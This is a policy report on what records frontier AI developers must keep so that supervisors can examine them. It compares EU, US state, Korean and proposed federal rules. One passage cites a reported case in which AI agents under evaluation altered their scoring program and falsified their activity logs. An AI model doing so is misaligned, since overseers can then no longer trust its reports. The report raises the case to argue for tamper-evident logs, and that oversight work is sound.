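# Record-keeping duties that make frontier AI development examinable

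## Why supervisors need records and what the basic terms mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Record-keeping duties legally require them to write down what happens while they build and run those models, and to keep what they write. Laws usually set the threshold for these duties by the amount of computing used in training, and sometimes by revenue or spending. The duties exist so that a supervisor, meaning a public body or a body it authorises, can check whether a developer meets its legal duties. A record here is information fixed at or near the time of an event and kept so that someone else can later check what happened. A memo that staff write in June about a decision they made in January is not a record of that decision, because they wrote it months afterwards.

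An examiner is a person who inspects a developer's records and practices, either for the supervisor or as a licensed independent verifier. Suppose an examiner asks in November whether the model now on sale is the one that passed the safety tests in the spring. To answer, the developer needs exact identifiers for the model its staff tested and the model its servers run today, and a dated list of changes in between. The usual identifier for a file is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if the file changes. If the two hashes match, the model files are the same. If the developer neither computed a hash in the spring nor kept a copy of the tested model, the examiner may never get an answer, no matter how wide her powers are.

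Outsiders cannot currently confirm that the model a company serves is the one described in its safety documents. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none published the information needed to confirm this. All nine gave their models dated or versioned names, and seven published quantitative safety results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 onward while it moved the underlying model through several versions. The study looked only at public material, so the companies may well hold better records internally. Checking would then require someone with a right to inspect those records, and the companies would need to have kept them.

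*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes two incidents that illustrate the practical problems of not knowing which version of a model is in use. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, which the company withdrew within four days. The public name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested the model the week before could not tell whether the results still held. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy.

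Testing the current model can show a supervisor how it behaves now, but not whether the developer had sound evidence when it decided to release it. The test results would also go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. Without a record of those changes, the supervisor cannot tell when it needs to test again.

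### How developers make a frontier model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, software adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text and other data. A training run is one continuous or resumed process of adjusting the weights, in pretraining or later. Engineers measure a run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). During the run, they save checkpoints, each a copy of the weights at one moment, sometimes with the data needed to resume the run.

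Later training turns the raw model into a product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a typical sequence: a "mid-training" stage to improve specific knowledge and capabilities, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal favours better outputs. Each stage starts from a checkpoint of an earlier one, and the path can branch. One branch may become the product, while another becomes a "helpful-only" version that staff use for testing and that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Model lineage is the record of which models, data and training steps a given model came from.

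An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often evaluate models while training is still under way, so the version tested may differ from the one released. xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, though the results in its model card are for the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), all evaluations of that earlier model used a "near-final" checkpoint. The difference between near-final and final may be trivial, but a reader can't tell from the card. An examiner with the lineage could look up which training steps came in between. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state which tested version, if any, was identical to the released one, and estimate the difference in capability if none was.

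Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to prevent harm from a model, such as misuse filters, refusal training, monitoring and access limits. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while other safeguards operate outside the model. For example, xAI served Grok 4 Fast to outside programmers with fixed instructions about its safety policy and filters on incoming requests. Developers sometimes switch these external safeguards off for testing. According to its *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI ran one group of evaluations without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. That is sensible, but the scores then describe the model alone rather than the product, and an examiner who did not know the safeguards were off would misread the results.

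Developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Supervisors cannot buy access to such a model and try it out, so they depend on records and whatever access the developer grants.

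Developers keep changing their systems after release. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the weights from changes to the system around them: standing instructions, filters, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. They found that governance frameworks apply mainly to the weights, although many changes happen in the surrounding system. In the November inspection, matching hashes would show only that the weights were identical to those in the spring tests. A filter could still be missing.

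### Recording, reporting, publishing, testing and auditing

Laws and proposals often combine several duties that drafters should keep separate. A duty to record requires the developer only to create information and keep it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is an example, although it covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, not frontier models as such. It requires that these systems can log events automatically over their lifetime. A company could comply without anyone reading the logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) distinguishes this logging duty from the Act's requirement of human oversight.

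Reporting means sending information to government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Because the notice is sent before the run starts, a developer could comply fully without keeping any record of what happened next.

California requires frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they apply standards and best practices, the trade publication CIO Dive reports. But a company could publish an excellent framework and still have no evidence that its staff follow it. The same information can be published for everyone or reported privately to regulators. Charnock and colleagues designed their list of disclosures for both uses and weighed the risks of disclosing each category, since some details that help a supervisor would also help an attacker or a competitor.

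A duty to submit to tests gives outsiders access to the model itself. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) discusses a proposal from Google under which companies would hand over models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The testers could run these tests without seeing any record of how the model was trained.

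An audit is a wider exercise, which Brundage and colleagues define as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It includes verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois had the only US AI law requiring third-party audits in July 2026. A legislature can require audits without requiring companies to keep records, but auditors must then work from whatever the company happened to keep, plus their own interviews and tests. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust, and at the lower grades auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them.

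A recording duty in turn needs a clause that gives the examiner a right of access, because records protect nobody if no one outside the company may read them. Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers now grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

### What makes a record examinable

An examiner can use a record if it is complete, if she can trust it, and if she can find and understand it without having worked at the company.

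A record is complete if it covers the events that bear on the examiner's question, including those that went badly. It need not include every file. If staff ran an evaluation five times and kept only the most reassuring result, the surviving file is accurate but misleading. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists evidence for each stage of development: logs of where training data came from and what the developer filtered out, snapshots of unreleased weights, the change history of training code, and both raw logs and finished reports from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The law must also set a retention period, which is how long the developer must keep each record, and specify which event starts it.

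To trust a record, an examiner needs some assurance that nobody rewrote it later. A tamper-evident record lets the examiner detect alterations, though it may not prevent them. The people with a motive to alter a record are usually employees, but AI agents can alter records too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a case from July in which AI agents under evaluation altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Record-keeping rules should therefore ensure that a model under test cannot edit the log of that test.

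The closest thing to a legal standard for making records easy to find and understand again comes from the rules on high-risk systems. Recital 71 of the EU's AI Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, calls for clear, comprehensible and up-to-date information on how developers built a system and how it performs. For a frontier developer, this would mean measures such as an index, one name per model across all teams, and a key to internal abbreviations. The records should also name people. *Who Can Say No?* argues for recording who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled that person, and what the outcome was. Records of release decisions should include the same information.

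A record can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a developer might keep a tamper-evident log that omits the training run in dispute, or hand over millions of accurate files with no index.

### Who might examine

Proposals differ on who the supervisor should be, and the choice affects which records matter most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a path that starts with notification, moves to a risk assessment before each frontier training run, and could end with regulators approving particular runs in advance, much as they approve rocket launches. Because a licensing authority of this kind would decide before a run starts, it would rely mostly on plans and forecasts, and would need records of earlier runs to judge whether the developer's past forecasts were accurate.

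Bank supervision is continuous. Supervisors receive regular reports, can demand almost any document, question staff, and choose what to pursue. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A comparable team at an AI developer would read ordinary working records as they accumulate, so it would need fewer documents prepared specially for it and more assurance that nobody had altered the originals. Evaluators based inside the company would still need records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers stationing evaluators at developers to check, for instance, agreed limits on training compute, and concludes that this check would depend on access to internal systems, records and technical staff.

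The model that has attracted the most attention in the United States is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers and is overseen by a federal agency. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out an AI version with mandatory membership, industry funding and a government supervisor that must approve its rules. Its enforcement staff would audit developers' practices from data selection through training to monitoring after release. The idea has had political setbacks over the past year. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan their own standards body without government oversight. The companies have not set out its enforcement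 powers. Unless a statute backs it, such a body could demand records only from companies that agree to provide them.

Licensed private verifiers are the remaining candidate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a discussion draft in Congress under which a federal centre would license organisations to provide ongoing oversight of frontier models for catastrophic risk. Fathom promotes this approach, so it is not a neutral source on its merits. California has enacted a version in which the state designates verifiers but developers do not have to use one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's procedures for suspending a verifier must take account of any failure to maintain adequate documentation, so verifiers are also expected to keep records.

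A licence for developers could work in a similar way. The authority would let a company train or release models above some threshold on condition that it keeps listed records and produces them on request. A missing record would breach the licence, and the authority could suspend the licence or refuse the next training run without first having to prove that a model is dangerous. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to keep good records.

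However, legislators can require developers to keep records without licensing them. Businesses must keep accounts for the tax authorities whether or not their trade requires a permit, and the EU's AI Act requires model providers to document their training processes but does not license them. Without licences, regulators have to enforce the duty through fines and court orders, which are slower than suspending a licence. But legislators can impose the duty before deciding what kind of supervisor they want. If the duty applied in 2027, a supervisor that opened in 2028 could examine training runs from the year before. Otherwise, it would have only the records that developers had chosen to keep.

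## What laws and current proposals require developers to record

The European Union has the broadest record-keeping duty now in force for frontier models. California's law, also in force, mainly makes developers publish documents and report incidents, and New York's will do much the same from January 2027. Illinois has added third-party audits. Legislators in California and New York previously voted to make developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but neither state's law includes that requirement.

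Drafters should decide whether a law will require developers to create records, keep existing ones, or both. If it only requires companies to keep their evaluation logs, a company that never logged its evaluations breaks no rule. If it only requires a current description of the model, staff can overwrite the spring version in the autumn, leaving examiners with no description of the model as it was in the spring.

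The table below separates the two duties and includes two American proposals alongside the laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. The United Kingdom has no statute of this kind.

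| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must create | What it must keep | Who may demand or receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Technical documentation on training, data, compute and evaluations; reports of serious incidents | An up-to-date version | AI Office; national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | A standard documentation form; descriptions of evaluations and mitigations; key risk decisions | Earlier versions as well | AI Office |
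| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, release reports, risk summaries, incident reports | Text it cut from published documents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; applies from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
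| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Safety framework and incident reports | Whatever evidence the audit needs | Third-party auditors |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | In force since January 2026 | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | No separate duty for frontier models | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending in committee | Framework, release reports, risk summaries, incident reports | Audit and assessment reports; for the largest companies, supporting materials | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department, Attorney General |
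| ARI blueprint | Proposal | Framework, evaluation results, quarterly filings on automated AI research | "Internal records" | Government examiners; accredited verifiers |

### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with an exemption for some open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

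Under Article 53, a provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, the compute, the training time, and the energy use. For systemic-risk models, the provider must add its evaluation strategies and results, its adversarial testing, and adaptations such as fine-tuning. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to document serious incidents.

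This duty requires providers to create records, but only for the model as a whole, not for each training run. An examiner might care more about a run that engineers abandoned because the model was behaving strangely than about the successful one, but a provider could leave out the abandoned run and give only one total for compute and one figure for training time.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can therefore request more than providers must record, but a provider that never wrote something down can truthfully answer that it has nothing to send. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to source code. These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply,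 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that breaches the underlying duty or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Providers may sign it or show compliance another way. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

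Under Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter, signatories complete a standard Model Documentation Form before releasing a model. They must update the form when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years, so an examiner can see what it said before each update. On the form, the company identifies any existing general-purpose model it modified to make this one and provides proof of authenticity, such as a hash, where available.

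Under Measure 1.3, signatories undertake to control the quality of the documentation, keep it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from "unintended alterations". Read literally, that phrase covers accidents but not an employee who deliberately rewrites a bad evaluation result. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu paraphrases the measure as protection from unauthorised modification, which would cover that employee unless a manager had approved the change. The Code encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but doesn't require any, so a company could comply with ordinary file permissions and no tamper-evident system.

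Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to describe in detail each systemic-risk model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations, and its safety mitigations. They must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment, and of their reasons for choosing particular methods. This second requirement is probably the most useful provision now in operation for an examiner who wants to know why a company thought a release was safe. Signatories don't have to keep the material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This avoids a lot of unnecessary filing, but it makes the reliability of the compiled file depend on the dated originals.

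The Code also requires a Model Report before release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An examiner can see from five samples what a test looked like, but can't tell whether the company scored the other several hundred answers correctly.

### The American states and the replication standard

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. It also had to record the tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep that record for as long as the model was available plus five years.

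This clause required companies to create and keep a record detailed enough for a competent outsider to run the same test. That gave companies and courts a practical standard to apply, whereas a list of required fields might soon have been out of date. However, the duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and the clause itself gave no outsider a right to see the record. The duty also concerned the procedure, so an outsider could repeat the test faithfully, get a different score, and have no way to tell which score was right.

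Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, and did not single out the test records. New York legislators put almost the same sentence into the first version of the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025.

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the replication standard. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish a justification within 30 days. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

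SB 53 expressly requires developers to keep only one kind of record. If they remove trade secrets or security details from a published document, they must keep the removed text for five years. This duty does not cover the test logs or working papers staff used to write the document, so a company could delete those logs and papers the day after publication without breaching the clause.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 the legislature rewrote it to follow California's model. The amended Act still requires a published framework, release reports and retention of redacted text. It gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It appears to drop the replication duty, the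 only provision in the first text that would have let an examiner check a safety test independently.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups Illinois's law with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Illinois also requires third-party audits. A company that is audited periodically will want to keep evidence, even if the law doesn't explicitly require it to. How much it keeps will depend on how demanding the auditors are, and companies usually choose and pay their own auditors.

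### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Article 32 applies to systems above a training-compute threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

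For "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring, Article 34 of the Act clearly requires companies to prepare and store documents that show what safety measures they took. A frontier model falls under this duty only if someone uses the model in one of those areas. The EU's logging duty for high-risk systems has the same limit.

### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies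 in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

With each new or substantially modified model, all frontier developers would have to publish a report that includes their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. If they redacted anything, they would have to keep what they removed for five years and send the government an unredacted copy of the report.

Large developers would also publish a safety framework, send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow the framework. The auditor would get access to all the records she reasonably needs, but the developer could forbid her to copy or remove anything. The developer would have to keep her report but not the evidence behind it, so someone who later doubted the report might have nothing to check it against.

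The only provision headed "recordkeeping" applies to the very large tier. These companies would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess them at least every six months. The developer and the verifier would both have to keep each assessment report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. Keeping the supporting materials is much better than keeping the report alone, but the requirement only preserves what already exists and probably doesn't cover anything the verifier never asked for.

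Enforcement of this duty is weak. The bill lists the subsections whose breach would cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day, and the list omits both recordkeeping and the duty to show the supporting materials to the government. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, but an order cannot restore deleted records. A verifier that lost its copies could lose its licence, while the developer would face no fine under this section for losing the same documents. The omission looks like a drafting error, because the retention duties in the lower tiers do carry the $1 million penalty. Adding the two missing subsections to the list would fix it.

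The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office also describes verifiers' access more generously than the bill does. The summary describes access to unredacted materials and records "at any time", while the bill requires the developer to grant "timely access upon request". A verifier could make a request at any time, but the company would have some time to respond, so she could not count on arriving unannounced and seeing the records as they stood that day. She would have to describe any material limit on her access in her report.

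Under the bill, the government could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is close to the aim of the old replication standard. But the bill does not require anyone to record the original tests in enough detail to reproduce them.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a dangerous model by emergency order. By default, the order would also cover any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. To apply the order, officials would need to know which models derive from the suspended one. A company with poor lineage records could break the order without realising it and face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

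The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its definitions of these areas do not mention a duty simply to keep records. A state could therefore argue that it could still impose one, as long as it did not also require developers to disclose the records or open them to auditors. A court might disagree, and even if the duty stood, it would not include a right of access to the records.

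H.R. 9925 began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill-tracking site LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December that Trahan had put forward a revised version without Obernolte. That version does not override stronger state laws. The original July wording is therefore more useful as an example of good and bad drafting of these clauses than as a guide to what Congress will pass.

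### Government examination and the newest bills

ARI would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Government examiners would inspect these developers from the start, with one team testing models and another examining safety practices. ARI compares the second team's role to the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over part of the work once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed.

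The blueprint is most specific about automated AI research. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter and report any material change within four business days. The figures would include the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human reviewed. Because an examiner can audit these measures, ARI prefers them to companies' own estimates of how many researcher-hours AI has saved.

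ARI's blueprint would also require developers to keep internal records, and would penalise them for failing to retain "the mandated records". This is simpler and stronger than the FRONTIER Act's approach, because a missing record would itself be an offence. However, the blueprint does not list which records the mandate covers. The mandate appears in the part about automated research, so it could be read narrowly, as covering only the data behind the quarterly filings, or more widely, as also covering evaluations and safeguards. The difference between these readings is large, and ARI acknowledges that its position on any final bill will depend on the statutory language.

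Two newer proposals go further than either of these. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft described by Hashim and colleagues, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal centre require developers to set and respect limits on the inputs to model development. If those inputs included compute, checking the limits would require compute records. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

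The same article reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors may be in place before any of these laws takes effect.

### Which records the laws reach

The next table compares the instruments across five types of record. "Express" means the text names this kind of information as something to record or keep. "Implied" means a developer could hardly meet some other duty without keeping it.

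| Instrument | Training runs | Compute | Lineage | Evaluations | Safeguard changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Express, in summary | Express, as a total | Implied | Express | Implied |
| EU Code of Practice | Express, in summary | Express, as a total | Express, in part | Express | Implied |
| California SB 53 | No | Implied | No | Implied | Implied |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | Implied | No | Implied | Implied |
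| Illinois SB 315 | Implied by audit | Implied by audit | Implied by audit | Implied by audit | Implied by audit |
| South Korea, Article 32 | No | Implied | No | Implied | Implied |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | Implied | Implied | Express, for assessment files | Implied |
| ARI blueprint | No | Express, for automated research | No | Implied | Implied |

Evaluations are the best covered, because nearly every instrument requires the developer to assess risks and report the result. But the developer usually has to record only the result. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text specified how detailed the underlying test record had to be, so their entries would have been stronger than any in the table.

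None of these texts expressly requires developers to record changes to safeguards. The EU rules require a provider to keep its description of the mitigations current, so a careful reader could compare two versions and work out that the provider had removed a filter. The reader would not necessarily learn when the filter was removed, who approved the change, or whether anyone tested the model afterwards. The American texts mostly deal with changes large enough to need a new report. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. The developer first judges whether a change is significant, and if it decides that loosening a filter was not, it need not record that decision.

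Requirements to record a model's lineage are nearly as limited. On the Code's form, a company must name the model it started from if that model was already on the market. It need not list internal branches, such as abandoned checkpoints and helpful-only versions.

An implied duty is also much harder to enforce than an express one. If a company has no lineage records, a supervisor under the FRONTIER Act would have to wait until their absence caused a breach of another requirement, such as an emergency order. An express duty would let the supervisor act on the missing records immediately.

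Every American law or bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations depends on companies knowing how much compute they have used, since otherwise they could not tell whether it applies to them. But a company that calculates its total at just under the threshold falls outside the law, and so has no duty under it to keep the calculation. The EU avoids this problem, at least for models on its market, because Article 53 requires most providers to document their compute even when they are well below the systemic-risk threshold. In the United States, the supervisor would have to accept the company's stated total or find another legal ground to request the calculation.

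## Choosing the records an examiner needs

A legislature could close these gaps by making frontier developers keep everything. But developers produce far more material than any supervisor could read, and some of it, such as model weights, attracts thieves wherever it is stored. It is better to start from the questions a supervisor has to answer. A drafter can then choose records in four steps:

1. Write the question so that it has a definite answer.
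2. Name the decision that depends on the answer. If the supervisor would do the same thing either way, drop the question.
3. Find the evidence that would settle the question even if the company would prefer a different answer.
4. Require that record and no other.

For example, "How much compute does this company use?" is too vague to lead to a decision. "Did this training run, including later fine-tuning, use more than 10²⁶ operations?" is better, because the answer helps determine whether California's law applies. To answer it, the examiner needs the company's total and the logs that engineers calculated it from, but not the training data or the code. The total alone is not enough, because a company close to the threshold has a reason to round down.

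Drafters will be tempted to skip the second step. For example, a supervisor with no power over staffing could do little with the number of people on a company's safety team, even though that number is interesting and easy to collect.

In an earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) started from categories instead. They sorted what they called "decision-relevant information" by subject and recipient. Details of development and deployment would go only to governments, while information on risks and mitigations would also go to other developers and independent experts. They acknowledged that the categories overlap. A technique for aligning a model, for instance, is both part of how the developer built it and a mitigation, so it is unclear who should receive the details. They also did not tie each item to a particular decision.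 Their list includes usage statistics, for example, which a government might or might not find useful.

The table below applies the four steps to eight questions.

| Question | Decision it informs | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a training run cross a legal threshold? | Whether the law applies | Compute total for the run, with the logs behind it |
| Is the released model the one staff tested? | Whether to accept the test results or order new tests | Hashes of both models, and a list of any training steps between them |
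| Which other models came from this one? | Which models a suspension order covers | Lineage records, including internal branches |
| Did the evaluations support the release? | Whether the developer followed its safety framework | Settings and results of every attempt, including unfavourable ones |
| Who approved internal use, and on what grounds? | Whether to restrict internal use | Dated approval naming the model, the permitted uses, the approver and any objections |
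| Which safeguards were active on a given day? | Whether to order the developer to restore one | Dated list of safeguard changes |
| What did staff know before an incident? | Whether to penalise the developer, and how heavily | Earlier warnings and test results, and how staff responded to them |
| What did the model do during an incident? | Whether to suspend the model, and what repairs to demand | Activity logs with the model version and the time of each action |

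Most of these records are short, except for the last two. Evidence of what staff knew is usually scattered across messages and tickets written for other purposes, and activity logs can be enormous.

### Three tests for including a record

The four steps produce a list of candidate records. Three tests help a drafter decide which of them every developer must keep all the time.

The most important test is whether lacking the record would change a supervisory decision. If it would not, drafters can leave the record out, however rare it is. The second test is whether anyone could reconstruct the fact later. Engineers can recompute a hash if they still have the weights, but nobody can reliably recover the reasons for a decision a year later, particularly if the decision turned out badly. The last test is whether only the developer holds the information. A cloud provider may have its own logs of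 the chips a customer used, and outside evaluators keep their own results.

The next table ranks some candidates, starting with those that would be hardest to replace.

| Record | Could someone reconstruct it? | Who else holds it? | When would its absence matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and objections behind an approval | No | Nobody | At any inspection | Always keep |
| Dated list of safeguard changes | No | Nobody | At any inspection | Always keep |
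| Forecast of a model's capabilities, made before training | No | Nobody, unless the developer reported it | When judging the next forecast | Always keep |
| Parent model and training steps | Rarely | Nobody | When an order covers related models | Always keep |
| Hash of each tested and released model | Only if the weights survive | Sometimes outside testers | At any inspection | Always keep |
| Evaluation results and settings behind a decision | Partly, by testing a saved checkpoint again | Outside testers, for their own tests | At any inspection | Always keep |
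| Compute log for each large run | Roughly, from chip numbers and dates | Cloud provider, in part | When a total is near a threshold | Always keep |
| Full activity logs of AI agents | No | Affected companies, in part | After an incident | Keep when triggered |
| Staff messages about a safety concern | No | Nobody | After an incident or complaint | Keep when triggered |
| Published model cards and papers | Yes | The public | Never, if the supervisor saves a copy | Not needed |
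| Energy source of a data centre | Yes | Utilities | Never, for safety decisions | Not needed |

Of the records to always keep, compute logs have the lowest priority, because an outsider could estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run. That estimate would be good enough for a run at ten times the compute threshold but useless for a run at 95% of it. Evaluation results are also partly replaceable, because a new test of a saved checkpoint would show how the model performs. But it would not show which results the managers saw when they approved the release, and the examiner may want to know that too.

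A duty to keep records "when triggered" only works if the records still exist when the trigger occurs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes a made-up but realistic audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule wiped the logs of an incident before anyone investigated it. The law therefore needs to require developers to keep all records in this group for a short default period, and to stop deleting them once a trigger occurs.

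### How the result compares with published lists

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives thirteen examples of evidence from across a model's life and pairs each with an audit test, which makes it more useful to a drafter than a list of documents alone. The table below condenses those examples, and the last column applies the three tests for a supervisor concerned with catastrophic risk.

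| Stage | Evidence | What an auditor would test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Charter and safety framework | Did the framework ever stop or change a decision? | Always keep, every version |
| Governance | Unredacted board and risk committee minutes | Did a release go ahead despite unresolved safety concerns? | Always keep |
| Governance | Statement of acceptable risk | Did any release exceed the stated limits? | Always keep |
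| Data | Records of where data came from | Can auditors trace a worrying output to its source? | Always keep, in summary |
| Data | Filtering logs | Did the filters remove known kinds of harmful content? | Always keep, if the developer counts filtering as a safeguard |
| Data | Privacy impact assessments | Did the company handle deletion requests on time? | Not needed; a matter for privacy law |
| Development | Snapshots of unreleased weights | Is the deployed version the one that staff tested for safety? | Always keep hashes; keep weights selectively |
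| Development | Change history of training code | Did anyone make unauthorised changes? | Always keep |
| Development | Bias test reports | Did staff deal with fairness problems before release? | Not needed for catastrophic risk |
| Before release | Unredacted red-teaming reports | Did the fixes address causes, or only particular prompts? | Always keep |
| Before release | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Did the testers try hard enough to draw out the capability? | Always keep |
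| After release | Usage and security logs | How did attackers behave in near misses, and did the controls work? | Keep when triggered |
| After release | Incident reports | Did incidents lead to changes in models, controls or policy? | Always keep |

The test matters for the entry on weights because hashes are enough to answer this question. An auditor needs the weights themselves only to retest the older version, which is a separate question and requires much more storage and security.

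The examples include no compute records, so they would not help an examiner decide whether a run crossed a threshold. They also include no dated list of safeguard changes. The change history covers the code and settings used in training, but a developer could remove a filter that runs outside the model without the change appearing there.

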